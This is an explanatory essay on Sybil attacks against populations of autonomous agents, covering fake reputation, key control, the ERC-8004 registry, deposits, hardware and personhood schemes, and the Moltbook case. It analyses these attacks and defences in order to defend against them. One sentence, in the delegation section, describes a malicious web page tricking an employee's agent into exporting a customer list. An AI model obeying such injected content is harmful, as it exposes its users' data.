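# Sybil Resistance in Populations of Autonomous Agents: Keys, Purchased Reputation and Receipts

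## What is a Sybil attack, and why are agent populations exposed to it?

In a Sybil attack, one party on a network acts through many identities and passes them off as independent. The name comes from *Sybil*, a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. Computer scientists have used it since 2002, at first for file-sharing and storage networks. The attack now matters for software agents too, because they increasingly find, choose and pay one another without a person checking each deal.

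Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to get four hundred pages of contracts translated. The agent finds twelve translation services in a public directory and has dealt with none of them. Eleven have a few ratings each. The twelfth has a hundred, nearly all excellent and each from a different customer, so the agent pays the twelfth. But one person runs both that service and all hundred customers. That person stole no passwords and forged no signatures, and every rating comes from the identity that appears to have posted it, but all hundred ratings reflect one person's opinion.

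An *agent* is a software system, usually built on a language model, that acts and transacts without step-by-step human direction. An *identity* is whatever other participants use to recognise an agent across dealings, such as an account name or a cryptographic key. The *controller* is the person, organisation or program that decides what an identity does. A *reputation system* collects reports about past dealings and turns them into a score that strangers can consult. The hundred customers are *Sybil identities*, which means that a single controller runs them all while presenting them as independent.

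*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), a proposal for an open agent architecture, lists two uses of fake identities, amplifying influence and evading punishment. An attacker evades punishment by *whitewashing*, which means abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. A whitewasher may run only one identity at a time, so looking for suspicious groups of identities will not find him.

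Running many agents is an attack only when their controller passes them off as independent. A freight company might have five hundred agents negotiating with warehouses, all openly under its own name, and a rule of one agent per controller would forbid that for no good reason.

### Keys, addresses and payments

Most open agent networks identify an agent by a key pair, which is two long, mathematically related numbers. The agent keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. It can sign any message with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the private key can produce that signature. Making a key pair requires no permission and practically no time, so a laptop can make thousands.

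A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. An account on it is an *address*, a string of characters derived from the public key, and a transaction is a signed instruction from that address. All those computers repeat the work of each transaction, so the network charges a fee for it, known as *gas*. The ledger can also hold programs, called contracts. Agents use the contracts of ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, to register identities and leave feedback on one another. These contracts have been live since January 2026.

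The payment protocol that comes up most often is x402, named after the mostly unused web status code 402, "Payment Required". According to the documentation from Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, a client first requests something from a server, which replies with a price, a recipient and the payment options it accepts. The client then repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The server asks a third party, the *facilitator*, to verify the payment. The server then does the work, has the facilitator settle the payment on the ledger, and returns the result. The money is usually USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. According to Cloudflare's *x402* documentation, the client needs no account, session or access key with the seller. That is convenient for software, but it also means that the seller learns nothing about the buyer beyond an address.

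The facilitator normally pays the gas fees, so a party can build a long payment history without paying them. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base over 280 days and put the total gas at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent per payment. The ledger shows three addresses for each payment (payer, recipient and facilitator), but it doesn't show whether one party controls both the payer and the recipient.

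### Douceur's argument

In 2002 the Microsoft researcher John Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network practically cannot check that two identities belong to two different parties.

He deliberately chose assumptions for his model that favor the defender. Participants can broadcast messages, every message arrives, and cryptography works, but participants have no direct physical knowledge of one another. To decide whether to accept a new identity, a participant can therefore rely only on a trusted agency, its own tests, or the word of identities it has already accepted. Without a trusted agency, only the last two are available.

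Two identities can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something together that one party could not do alone, which means using up a limited resource. Douceur considers communication, storage and computation. To test computation, the tester picks a random number y and asks for an x and a z such that hashing x, y and z joined together gives an output ending in n zero bits. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that nobody can reverse, so the answer has to be found by trial and error. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, but the tester can still check an answer with a single calculation.

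Resource tests have two weaknesses. First, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass the test ρ times, and so can present ρ identities. If the network wants to admit cheap phones, the test has to be one that a cheap phone can pass, and a data centre can pass that test thousands of times. Second, unless the tester challenges all identities at the same moment, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine, and the number of fake identities has no limit. Storage tests are a partial exception, since the tester can keep demanding random excerpts of the stored data, but they only work if the data fills most of each participant's disk.

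Vouching does not solve the problem. If the network accepts any identity that q accepted identities vouch for, an attacker who obtains q identities, by recruiting accomplices or by having enough hardware, can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Even an attacker with minimal resources gains if honest participants do their testing at different times. With 10,000 honest participants and a rule of ten vouchers, the attacker can divide the participants into a thousand groups of ten and visit the groups one after another, showing each a new identity while reusing the same hardware. He ends up with a thousand identities, each with ten honest vouchers. A system that could survive a third of its *identities* being hostile would then survive only about one in three thousand of its *participants* being hostile.

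Resource tests therefore work only if everyone has nearly the same resources, all participants test all identities simultaneously, and vouchers outnumber the bad participants in the whole system. Douceur seems right that these conditions are unrealistic for any large network.

Douceur's result leaves open defences that rely on an authority, even an implicit one, so it does not prove Sybil attacks unstoppable, though people sometimes cite it that way. A network that identifies its members by internet address relies on the bodies that hand out those addresses, and one that uses keys built into hardware relies on the manufacturer. Douceur warns that such borrowed protection can vanish when somebody changes the underlying system for unrelated reasons. Some agent commerce already relies on an authority. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report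 for the Australian government, describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase for a cardholder. The cardholder is a bank customer whose identity the bank knows.

The first difficulty is that an attacker with a thousand times the resources gets a thousand identities. But the attacker has to pay for those resources, and a high enough price may be sufficient protection. *Identity Amortization* (2026), a paper on the economics of fake identities, examines this question for systems that require some resource before they admit an identity.

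The argument also does not cover defences that let fakes in but limit what they can do. Douceur wanted to store copies of a file with several parties and be sure that they were distinct, so every undetected fake was a failure. A buyer choosing a translator can tolerate any number of fakes as long as they do not affect the choice. *Identity Amortization* mentions a family of such methods from the 2000s, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit. They rely on the fact that an attacker can create any number of identities but only a limited number of links of trust from honest participants to them.

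### What is different about software agents

All of this was true of file-sharing programs. Agents change the economics and remove some of the clues that investigators used to rely on.

Agent populations are exposed to Sybil attacks partly because agents are cheap to create. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a reputation scheme for knowledge bases that agents write together, acknowledges that an adversary can use a program to start thousands of agents at a marginal cost near zero. The scheme makes newcomers wait before they gain influence, but the paper calls this a weak barrier against anyone patient.

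Then there is plausibility. A fake customer once needed a person to write its reviews and answer its messages, or else it sounded like a script. A language model can keep up a great many distinct characters at once, and in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, an agent's personality is a text file that its owner can edit at will. Comparing what the agents write is a poor way to catch this. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formal argument that similarity between reports cannot in general settle whether they are independent: two identical reports may rest on separate observations, while two very different ones may be rewordings of a single observation. (That paper is after a somewhat different problem, which arises even when nobody is cheating. Ten agents that repeat one source have supplied one piece of evidence.)

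Human platforms can, as a last resort, ask for a face, a passport or physical presence at a meeting. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), on trust between agents and blockchains, notes that such proof-of-personhood schemes do not work for agents, which have no biological body. By default, an agent has no legal name either. Requiring a verified person behind every agent would identify the controller but would not settle how many agents that person may run. The paper suggests that fingerprints of the underlying model, statements from operators, or deposits of money might make an agent unique. It finds no current standard that lets a protocol count agents as distinct entities.

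The loss of clues gets less attention and seems at least as serious. Investigators of fake trading look for accounts that act at machine speed, trade in identical amounts and are funded from a common source. Ling and colleagues point out that honest agents fit this description too. Bot-like behavior is therefore no longer evidence that an account is fake. An agent is behaving normally if it pays a tenth of a cent per request, thousands of times a day, from a wallet that its owner's company tops up along with fifty others.

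In a deal between agents, the victim is also software. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), which proposes a defence for agent payments, describes markets where agents select and pay providers without human review of the individual counterparty. A person might question why a provider's hundred customers all appeared on the same day, but an agent that reads only the average score would miss the pattern.

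Zhang and colleagues give more than 550,000 registered agent identities on blockchain-based markets by October 2026. The news site The Defiant (2026) had reported growth from 337 at the start of the year to nearly 130,000 around March. The live tracker on ASPERN's *Rating changes* page showed 2,358,039 registrations under ERC-8004 around the end of November, with 2,064,703 "distinct owners". It is hard to say whether the counts cover different blockchains or somebody registered agents in bulk that autumn. An owner here is an address, and one person can hold a million addresses, so a ratio of little more than one agent per owner doesn't show that the agents belong to different people. A registered agent may also not be a working service. When ASPERN probed 2,088 agent hosts on 30 November, 279 gave a successful response.

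### Moltbook

Outsiders can rarely see how many parties control a population of agents, but a security lapse in early 2026 gave them a look at one case. Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and meant only for posts by AI agents, opened on 28 January and claimed 1.5 million registered agents within days. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz then found its main database open to anyone on the internet. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register agents in a loop, with no rate limit, and the site could not check that an "agent" was an AI.

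The ratio of 88 agents to 1 owner has become the standard figure, but one man's experiment may have inflated it. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported for the Associated Press that Gal Nagli of Wiz had told his own agent to register a million users. If that million is part of the 1.5 million, it makes up two thirds of the total, and the other owners average about thirty agents each. Either average is a poor guide to the typical owner. The correction doesn't make Moltbook look much better, because it means one person could triple the site's apparent population. Nagli told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could register a million agents in minutes.

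Most of the registered agents seem never to have done anything. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected posts from the site's first forty days and found 120,811 distinct authors, less than a tenth of the registrations. They also report that one unauthenticated request created an agent, which a human then verified by email and a post on X.

Some of the agents that did post were plainly not independent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments over two weeks, with timing coordinated to within a second. After the site's operators stepped in, the accounts' share of activity fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. This is an example of Douceur's exception, since Moltbook had a central authority that could act. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched 27,270 agents for signs of shared control, such as duplicate posts,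 matching hours of activity and numbered variants of one name. It found at least one sign in 13.7% of them, but three or more in only twenty agents. The 13.7% figure could be too high, because one of the signs was an agent replying to itself, which isn't evidence of a second identity, and because honest agents may copy the same popular template. It could also be too low, because the search would miss a controller who varied the names, texts and hours.

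The open database also contained the access credentials of every agent on the site, including those with the highest "karma", Moltbook's reputation score. Anyone who copied a credential could post as that agent, with its existing karma.

A buyer who meets a well-rated stranger, on Moltbook or in the translation directory, therefore needs to find out three things. The first is who holds the key, and whether the same party held it last month. The second is whether the identity got its reputation by serving independent customers, by buying it, or by praising itself through other identities. The third is what record, if any, shows that each rating came from a real transaction that cost someone something.

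## What does control of a key prove about an agent?

When a purchasing agent finds a translation service in a directory, it sees a name, a score and a public key. Before paying, it can check that the party it has reached has the use of the matching private key. The usual method is a *challenge and response*:

1. The buyer picks a long random number that it has never used before (a *nonce*) and sends it to the service.
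2. The service signs the nonce with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The buyer runs a verification algorithm on the nonce, the signature and the public key from the directory. The algorithm accepts only if all three match.

The nonce has to be fresh because anyone can copy a signature. If the buyer sent the same number every time, an eavesdropper could record one correct answer and replay it. Nobody can prepare the answer to a new random number in advance, and computing it requires the private key. So the buyer learns only that someone able to use this key answered after the buyer sent the challenge.

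The signer may not even be the party the buyer is talking to. A fraudster can pose as the service, forward the buyer's nonce to the real service as his own challenge, and pass the real signature back. The remedy is to sign more than a bare nonce, so that a signature meant for one party is useless to another. *CIS-8004*, Concordium's agent registry standard for its blockchain, does this when an agent registers a new wallet. The wallet must sign a 123-byte message that includes the address of the registry contract, so the signature will not work at a different registry.

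A successful check also proves control of the key only at that moment. If the buyer tests the key once and then accepts unsigned messages for an hour, it has no proof of who sent them. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that agents sign every operation, each with its own nonce and timestamp. But in an April 2026 survey of more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Sharif, who works for a security company, found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replay.

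### From the key to the agent

A thief who copies a private key leaves the original in place, so the thief and the owner can both answer every challenge, and the buyer cannot tell them apart. The access credentials in Moltbook's open database had the same weakness.

An operator can also have honest reasons to copy an agent. One with too many customers might start ten copies of the translation agent, all with the same memory and key. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), which sets out rules for moving an agent between models and servers, raises the question of whether two processes with the same copied memory are both the original. Sharif's draft would give every running instance its own identity, which makes it easier to trace a mistake to one copy. But the ten copies would then look like ten services, whereas with a shared key they would count as one. Separate identities are therefore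 acceptable only if the operator openly links them.

A valid signature also does not show that the key has the same holder as last month. Two successful challenges a month apart prove only that somebody could use the key on both days. In between, an employee may have left and taken the key, or the company may have emailed it to whoever bought the service. A public ledger would not record either event, because neither involves a transaction on it.

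Control of one key is no evidence about who controls other keys, which is the most important gap for Sybil attacks. The person behind the hundred fake customers in the translation directory can answer a hundred challenges correctly because he holds all hundred keys. Longer keys or more frequent challenges would not stop him.

Public ownership records are limited evidence of who controls an agent, because they identify each owner only by an address. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined ERC-8004 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The top 1% of owning wallets held 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum but only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. The lower figure need not mean more independent owners, since one controller may use many addresses. Xiong and colleagues attribute part of the concentration on Ethereum to platforms that register agents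 and distribute the identities, so one address there may represent many controllers.

An agent can also change completely while its key stays the same. Suppose the translation service earned its early ratings with an expensive model. Its operator can switch to a cheap one overnight, rewrite the instructions and remove the legal dictionary the agent used to consult. The key is stored separately, in a configuration file or a signing service, and still works as before. *SoulAuth* (2026), an identity system for long-lived agents, states this limit explicitly. It can record that events before and after a migration belong to one identity, but it does not determine whether the memory, model, policy or behavior still amounts to the same mind.

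*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a way to measure the change. A language model's outputs vary from run to run, so a before-and-after comparison would find differences even if nothing had changed. The method therefore measures how much the outputs vary between two sessions with the same configuration, then compares the old model with the new one. An independent model scores the outputs without access to the agent's internal state. The agent's identity has drifted if the difference between models exceeds the variation between sessions.

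An operator can run this test, but a customer usually can't, because the old version is gone by the time the customer wants to compare. A cautious customer could keep a few test documents and the translations it received, then submit the documents again later.

Alternatively, the seller could prove what it is running. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* treats code replacement as a threat in its own right and proposes a credential that binds together the responsible user, the agent's code and an identity on a ledger. Its prototype measures the overhead of the proofs, but not yet the cost of running the scheme on a ledger. I would expect such a credential to catch changes to the agent's own code.<br>

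 If that code calls a model over the internet, however, the provider can change the model while the code stays identical.

### The ERC-8004 identity registry

ERC-8004 now gives each agent a permanent number that is separate from any key. The first draft of the standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), gave each agent a number, a web domain and a single address, and let only that address change the entry. The later text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* turned the entry into a token in ERC-721, a common format for unique digital items that people can hold and transfer. The full identifier combines the agent's number with the blockchain and the registry's address, so agent 22 on Base and agent 22 on Ethereum have different identifiers.

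Whoever holds the token owns the agent and can transfer it or appoint operators to manage it. The token points to a *registration file*, usually stored off the ledger, which gives the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where it takes requests.

The same text makes the agent's wallet an optional entry and does not require proof that it belongs to the agent. The deployed contracts are stricter. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry*, a guide from a blockchain infrastructure company, registration writes the owner's address into a reserved wallet slot. To change it, the owner must submit a signature from the new wallet. Without that rule, an owner could claim a stranger's wallet, along with its payment history. Chain.Love's *erc-8004-contracts*, a version of the contracts for the blockchain Filecoin, has the same rules. The wallet can both receive the agent's payments,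 as Xiong and colleagues describe, and be the one the agent signs with, as Quicknode describes.

A transfer affects each part differently:

| Part of the record | After a transfer |
| --- | --- |
| Agent number | Stays the same |
| Owner | Changes to the new holder's address |
| Registration file | Stays in place until the new owner points the token to another file |
| Wallet | The contract clears it, and the new owner has to register one |
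| Feedback | Stays with the agent number |

After a transfer, a buyer who looks up the number sees the old ratings with a new owner. Quicknode explains that the designers intended this because teams hand agents over and companies acquire other companies. Sharif's draft instead makes an agent's identity non-transferable.

The ledger keeps a public log of transfers and file changes, so a careful buyer can see that an agent has changed hands. But the owner can also hand over the private key, which leaves no entry in the log. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* describes another route, in which a project ties an agent to a separate "master" token whose owner controls the agent. When the master token is sold, the ownership record in the ERC-8004 registry doesn't change, so a buyer who watches only that registry would miss the sale.

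Using separate keys for the owner and the wallet limits the damage from a stolen key. The running agent needs access to the wallet's key, so that key is easier to steal, but the owner can replace it and keep the number and the ratings. A thief with the owner's key can transfer the token, change the file and register his own wallet. The registering address starts out in both roles, so an operator who never changes the default uses one key for both.

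The default also gives fifty agents the same wallet if an operator registers them all from one address. The wallet alone then does not show which agent signed a message or earned a payment. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that only about 21% of agents had an owner with no other agents. The remaining 79% would share wallets if their owners all kept the default, though some surely did not.

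According to Ethereum's text, the registry can tie a file to an agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. Checking them is left to customer feedback and a separate validation registry, where others could re-run the agent's work or check a signed statement from secure hardware about the code it is running. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of the validation registry on the three blockchains by mid-May. An operator can therefore replace the model behind a web address without leaving a trace on the ledger.

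### Identifiers that outlive their keys

If an agent's identity is its key, the agent loses that identity when it loses the key or replaces it after a theft. *Decentralised identifiers* (DIDs), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made a standard in 2022, avoid this. A DID is a short string that software can look up to obtain a document listing the public keys currently valid for that identifier. The controller can replace a key by editing the document, and the DID stays the same.

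Each DID includes the name of its *method*, which determines where the DID document is kept and whether the key can be replaced. The did:web method keeps the document on a web domain, and some other methods keep it on a ledger. The did:key method derives the identifier from the key, so the key can't be replaced without changing the identifier.

To challenge an agent with a DID, the verifier must first look up the current key in the agent's DID document. A valid answer then proves that someone could use a key the document currently lists. Ultimate control of the DID rests with whoever can edit the document, because they can replace the signing key. With did:web, that includes anyone who takes over the domain. ERC-8004 has much the same structure, with the agent number as the identifier, the wallet as the replaceable key and the owner as the editor.

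Replacing a key makes old signatures harder to check. Suppose the translation service replaces its key in March after a theft in February. A buyer checking a January signature needs the January key, so somebody has to keep a history of the changes. The thief can also put a false date on a message, so a January date is weak evidence unless an independent record, such as a ledger entry, shows that the signature existed before the theft.

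DIDs don't limit how many identities a controller can have. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer proposed adding a DID to each registration and checking that no two agent numbers use the same one. A controller could still register two agents by creating a DID for each.

### Delegation

In delegation, a person or firm signs a statement that the holder of an agent's key may act for them. A law firm might state that the holder of a certain key may order translations for it, up to €500 per order, until the end of the year. The agent presents this statement with its answer to the challenge. The seller checks the firm's signature on the statement and the agent's signature on the nonce, and should also check that the firm has not withdrawn the permission.

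Many agents just use their owner's credentials. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post on a security blog, points out that the owner's name then appears in every log. If a malicious web page tricks an employee's agent into exporting a customer list at night, the logs attribute the export to the employee. OAuth, the widely used standard for letting one service act on a user's account at another, has had a fix since January 2020. Its token exchange extension allows a single token to identify both the person who delegated and the agent that is acting. Darinor reports that most agent systems do not use it.

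Delegation gives the seller someone to hold responsible and a limit on what the agent may do. It can also reveal shared control, since a buyer can count a hundred customers as one if they all present statements from the same firm. But a Sybil attacker would make a new "firm" key for each fake customer, and each statement would still verify. Delegation helps against him only if the verifier has an independent reason to believe the delegating party is real, such as a bank's knowledge of its customer.

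A valid delegation also does not make the agent obey the limits it sets. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) addresses this with a wallet that carries out a transaction only if it comes with cryptographic proof that the action complies with the owner's policy. In a draft described in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, regulated token contracts would instead confirm that an agent's mandate is valid before letting the agent move money.

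Identifying an agent's controller reduces privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that a service can often establish that an agent has authority without learning who granted it, and worries about identifiers that let different services connect one person's activities. This concern conflicts with Sybil resistance, because a link that would show a buyer that a hundred customers have one controller would also let a data broker track that controller.

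### Standards in late 2026

OAuth, its token exchange extension and DIDs are finished standards, but none was designed for agents. Most agent-specific work is still in draft, and the drafts differ a good deal in standing. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An individual draft has no formal standing and lapses after six months. A working group may adopt a draft, but an adopted draft is not yet a standard.

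Agent identity came up repeatedly at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November. Flanagan reports that the OAuth and workload identity (WIMSE) groups jointly discussed whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. A third session, AUDIT, dealt with tracing what agents do. The IETF agenda describes AUDIT as an exploratory meeting, not a working group, and the session allowed no presentations of proposed solutions.

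The AI Identity Management System (AIMS) is a WIMSE working-group draft. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) also describes two unrelated proposals, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's proposal has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026) is another individual draft, whose authors include staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. In it, the platform that hosts an agent vouches for the agent with an identifier that the platform never reassigns. A service that trusts the platform can then recognise a returning agent without registering it beforehand. This would help with continuity, but it requires relying on the platform as an authority. The draft does not cover agents that act on behalf of a user.

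The Ethereum wallet standard ERC-8196 has "Final" status, but it depends on ERC-8126, which verifies agents by their ERC-8004 number. ERC-8004 was still a draft in July, according to the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026), six months after its contracts went live.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk on 10 November about that feedback and NIST's next steps.

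## Can identities be made costly to multiply?

The man behind the translation directory's hundred fake customers could make a key for each one because keys are free. If each identity required something scarce, such as money, a certified chip, a living person or a friend's trust, he would need a hundred of those, or at least a good many.

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests judging such schemes by what an attacker pays for each additional approved key. Ideally the first key would be free and every later one infinitely expensive. Real schemes fall short of this in different ways.

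### Fees and deposits

The simplest scheme is a registration fee. The scarce resource is money, the registry checks that each payment arrived, and N identities cost N times the fee.

Suppose an attacker gains g from each extra identity, which costs him c. If g is always the same, he makes as many identities as he can if g exceeds c, and otherwise makes none. Usually g shrinks as he adds more, because the hundredth excellent rating impresses buyers less than the second. He then stops when the next identity would gain him less than c.

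Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, give an example in which a system divides a reward R equally among all identities. A player with x identities, facing y identities that belong to others, makes a profit of Rx/(x+y) − cx. Their numbers are R = 10, c = 0.1 and y = 3, and they compare one identity with two. Adding the xth identity raises the player's share by Ry/((x+y)(x+y−1)), which makes it easy to carry the example further:

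| Identities | Share of the reward | Fees | Profit | Gain from the last identity, before its fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 3.80 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 0.50 | 5.75 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 8.24 | 1.40 | 6.84 | 0.110 |
| 15 | 8.33 | 1.50 | 6.83 | 0.098 |

The attacker stops at fourteen identities, with 82% of the reward. To deter him from adding even a second, the fee would have to exceed 1.50, fifteen times the current fee. A fee of 1.50 would take 60% of the 2.50 that an honest player with one identity receives. This proportion rises with the number of other players, y, as y/(y+2), and reaches 98% when there are 98 others.

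The alternative is to reduce g. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna describe rules for sharing a reward under which nobody gains by splitting into several identities, even when identities are free. The total payout shrinks as more identities claim it, so a large group of honest players also receives less in total than a small one.

In a marketplace, an attacker may gain far more from an identity than an honest agent does. If each fake customer brings the translation service $5 in extra profit, the fee has to be above $5 to deter the attack. An honest agent that buys weather data, gaining its owner half a cent per one-cent request, needs a thousand purchases to earn back a $5 fee. An agent started for one afternoon's work will never make that many. The registry can't solve this by charging more for a controller's tenth identity than for the first, because it would have to link all ten to the same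 controller.

Agents that register on a blockchain already pay a gas fee, but it is tiny. Based on Ling and colleagues' figures for Base, registering a thousand identities would cost about $260 even if each registration used a hundred times as much gas as a payment.

A registry can instead require a deposit that it refunds when the agent leaves. The owner then loses only what the money would have earned elsewhere, which at 5% a year is 25 cents a year on a $5 deposit. An attacker benefits equally, and could hold a thousand identities for $250 a year by tying up $5,000. For each identity to cost $5 a year, the deposit would have to be $100.

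Deposits do have one real advantage over fees, which is that the cost grows with time. An honest agent that registers for a day forgoes about 1.4 cents on its $100, while a fake customer has to stay registered for as long as its rating counts. This only works if ratings lapse when the deposit goes back. Otherwise the attacker can pass the same $100 through all hundred customers in turn, just as Douceur's attacker solved one puzzle after another on the same machine. The $100 is also harder for a student to find than for a well-funded fraudster. (Some systems confiscate the deposits of proven cheats, which adds a penalty to the cost of entry.)

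### Certified chips

A registry can require hardware instead of money. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft last revised in late October, proposes a worldwide registry in which each of the strongest identities needs its own physical device. Drake runs 1id.com, a company that already enrols agents under the scheme.

Most recent PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or its firmware equivalent, with a built-in key that the manufacturer has certified. Enrolment goes roughly like this:

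1. The agent sends the manufacturer's certificate to a *registrar*, a company accredited to enrol agents, which checks it against a list of accepted manufacturers.
2. The registrar encrypts a secret to the built-in key. Only that chip can recover the secret, and it uses it to authenticate its replies while it creates a signing key for the agent. The registrar then knows that the signing key sits inside the certified chip.
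3. The registrar hashes the built-in public key into a fingerprint and submits it to a central registry, which refuses any fingerprint that already belongs to another identity.
4. The registry issues a permanent identifier and reserves the chip for it forever, even if the agent later shuts down.

One chip may carry several certified keys, for different algorithms. If each registrar accepted whichever key the agent offered, one chip could yield several identities, so the draft has all registrars use the same kind of key. There can also be only one registry, since two would each give the same chip an identity. Drake acknowledges that this concentrates power, and proposes public rules and off-site copies of the data so that another operator could take over.

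Agents without a suitable chip can still join, at a lower tier:

| Tier | Where the key is | Does each identity need its own device? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sovereign | Certified TPM | Yes |
| Portable | Certified smart card or security token | Yes |
| Enclave | Protected area of a processor | No, the holder can often make more keys |
| Virtual | Cloud provider's protected key or simulated TPM | No, the provider can make more |
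| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

Drake's May version claimed that N identities would require N physical devices and that large-scale fraud would be "economically infeasible". The October version limits the claim to the top two tiers, and even there it no longer claims a fixed ratio of identities to devices, because a manufacturer could certify a new key for an old chip.

If a security token costs $30, the hundred fake customers cost $3,000, which would stop a small fraud but not a large one. The attacker pays once and can use the tokens for years, although he cannot give a token a new identity after its first one gets a bad reputation. A criminal who controls ten thousand hacked computers may already have ten thousand security chips.

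A dishonest registrar is a worse problem. It can invent fingerprints for chips that don't exist, and the registry's records will show only that nobody has used those numbers before. The draft states that the central index does not limit the damage from such a registrar. The remedies are audits and loss of accreditation, so a buyer who relies on the sovereign label must trust the company that issued it.

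The scheme can also cause problems for honest agents. A server that hosts two hundred agents normally has one TPM, which supports one sovereign identity, so the other 199 need separate tokens or a lower tier. Someone who buys a used laptop may find that its chip is already reserved for a stranger's agent.

Enrolment in the software tier is free, though registrars are supposed to limit its rate and volume. The tier's effect on Sybil resistance depends on how much weight buyers give software-only customers. If buyers give them full weight, the attacker will register his hundred identities there, but ignoring them also means ignoring every honest agent without hardware.

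### Verified people

*Proof of personhood* schemes give each person at most one credential, so the number of people limits the number of credentials. Reid and colleagues list proof of personhood among the basic controls against Sybil attacks. They compare it to the checks that websites already make with official documents, phone numbers and credit cards, and note that these checks are hard to scale.

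Other schemes avoid documents. World scans a person's iris with a special device and compares the resulting code with those of everyone already registered. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World launched tools for banks in October 2026 that combine proof of a live human with verification of AI agents. Members of Idena, a blockchain network, all solve picture puzzles at the same time, in a window so short that one person has time for only one account. This meets Douceur's condition that a network must test all identities simultaneously, with human attention as the limited resource.

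Even if N identities require N people, an attacker can hire them, as happened at Idena. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Its puzzles verified that participants were human, but hidden pools of accounts soon formed. "Puppeteers" controlled most of the pools and, at best, paid the members to prove periodically that they were unique. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, a forum post on the same research, reports that three entities controlled about 19% of the accounts and collected about 24% of the rewards. Idena afterwards began to tie rewards to the money each identity staked.

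The Idena case seems to me the most important evidence on personhood schemes, because the test worked. A real, distinct human passed the test for each account and then let someone else run the account, so better cameras or harder puzzles would not have helped.

In the earlier calculation, c is now the price at which people will sell a verified account, rather than the cost of passing the check. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna note that when attackers buy identities from others, the cost follows supply and demand. Someone who never meant to use an account may sell it for very little. Where a network pays every account an income, as Idena did, a puppeteer can pay recruits from that income.

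*Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) proposes to repeat the check indefinitely. Each identity has to keep supplying real-time human effort, which one person cannot easily spread across many identities. A buyer of accounts would have to keep paying people for as long as he used the accounts, but the puppeteers were already paying people to come back for periodic tests. The puzzles also have to stay beyond the reach of AI, and the same paper observes that traditional CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, are becoming less effective.

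Repeated checks are poorly suited to agents. If each agent needs one thirty-second challenge a day, the freight company with five hundred agents has to spend more than four hours a day completing challenges.

Every personhood test also excludes some people. Some have no passport or phone, some cannot see a visual puzzle, and some live far from an iris scanner or do not want a company to scan their eyes. Offering several ways to get a credential would include more of them, but unless the issuers compare records, one person can get a credential each way.

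### Links of trust

SybilGuard (2006) and its successor SybilLimit (2008), both by Haifeng Yu and colleagues, treat participants as points in a network and relationships of trust as links between them. Both systems rely on the scarcity of links from honest participants, which an attacker cannot create without their consent. If the attacker has fooled only a few honest people, only a few links, called *attack edges*, join his region of the network to the rest, however large that region is.

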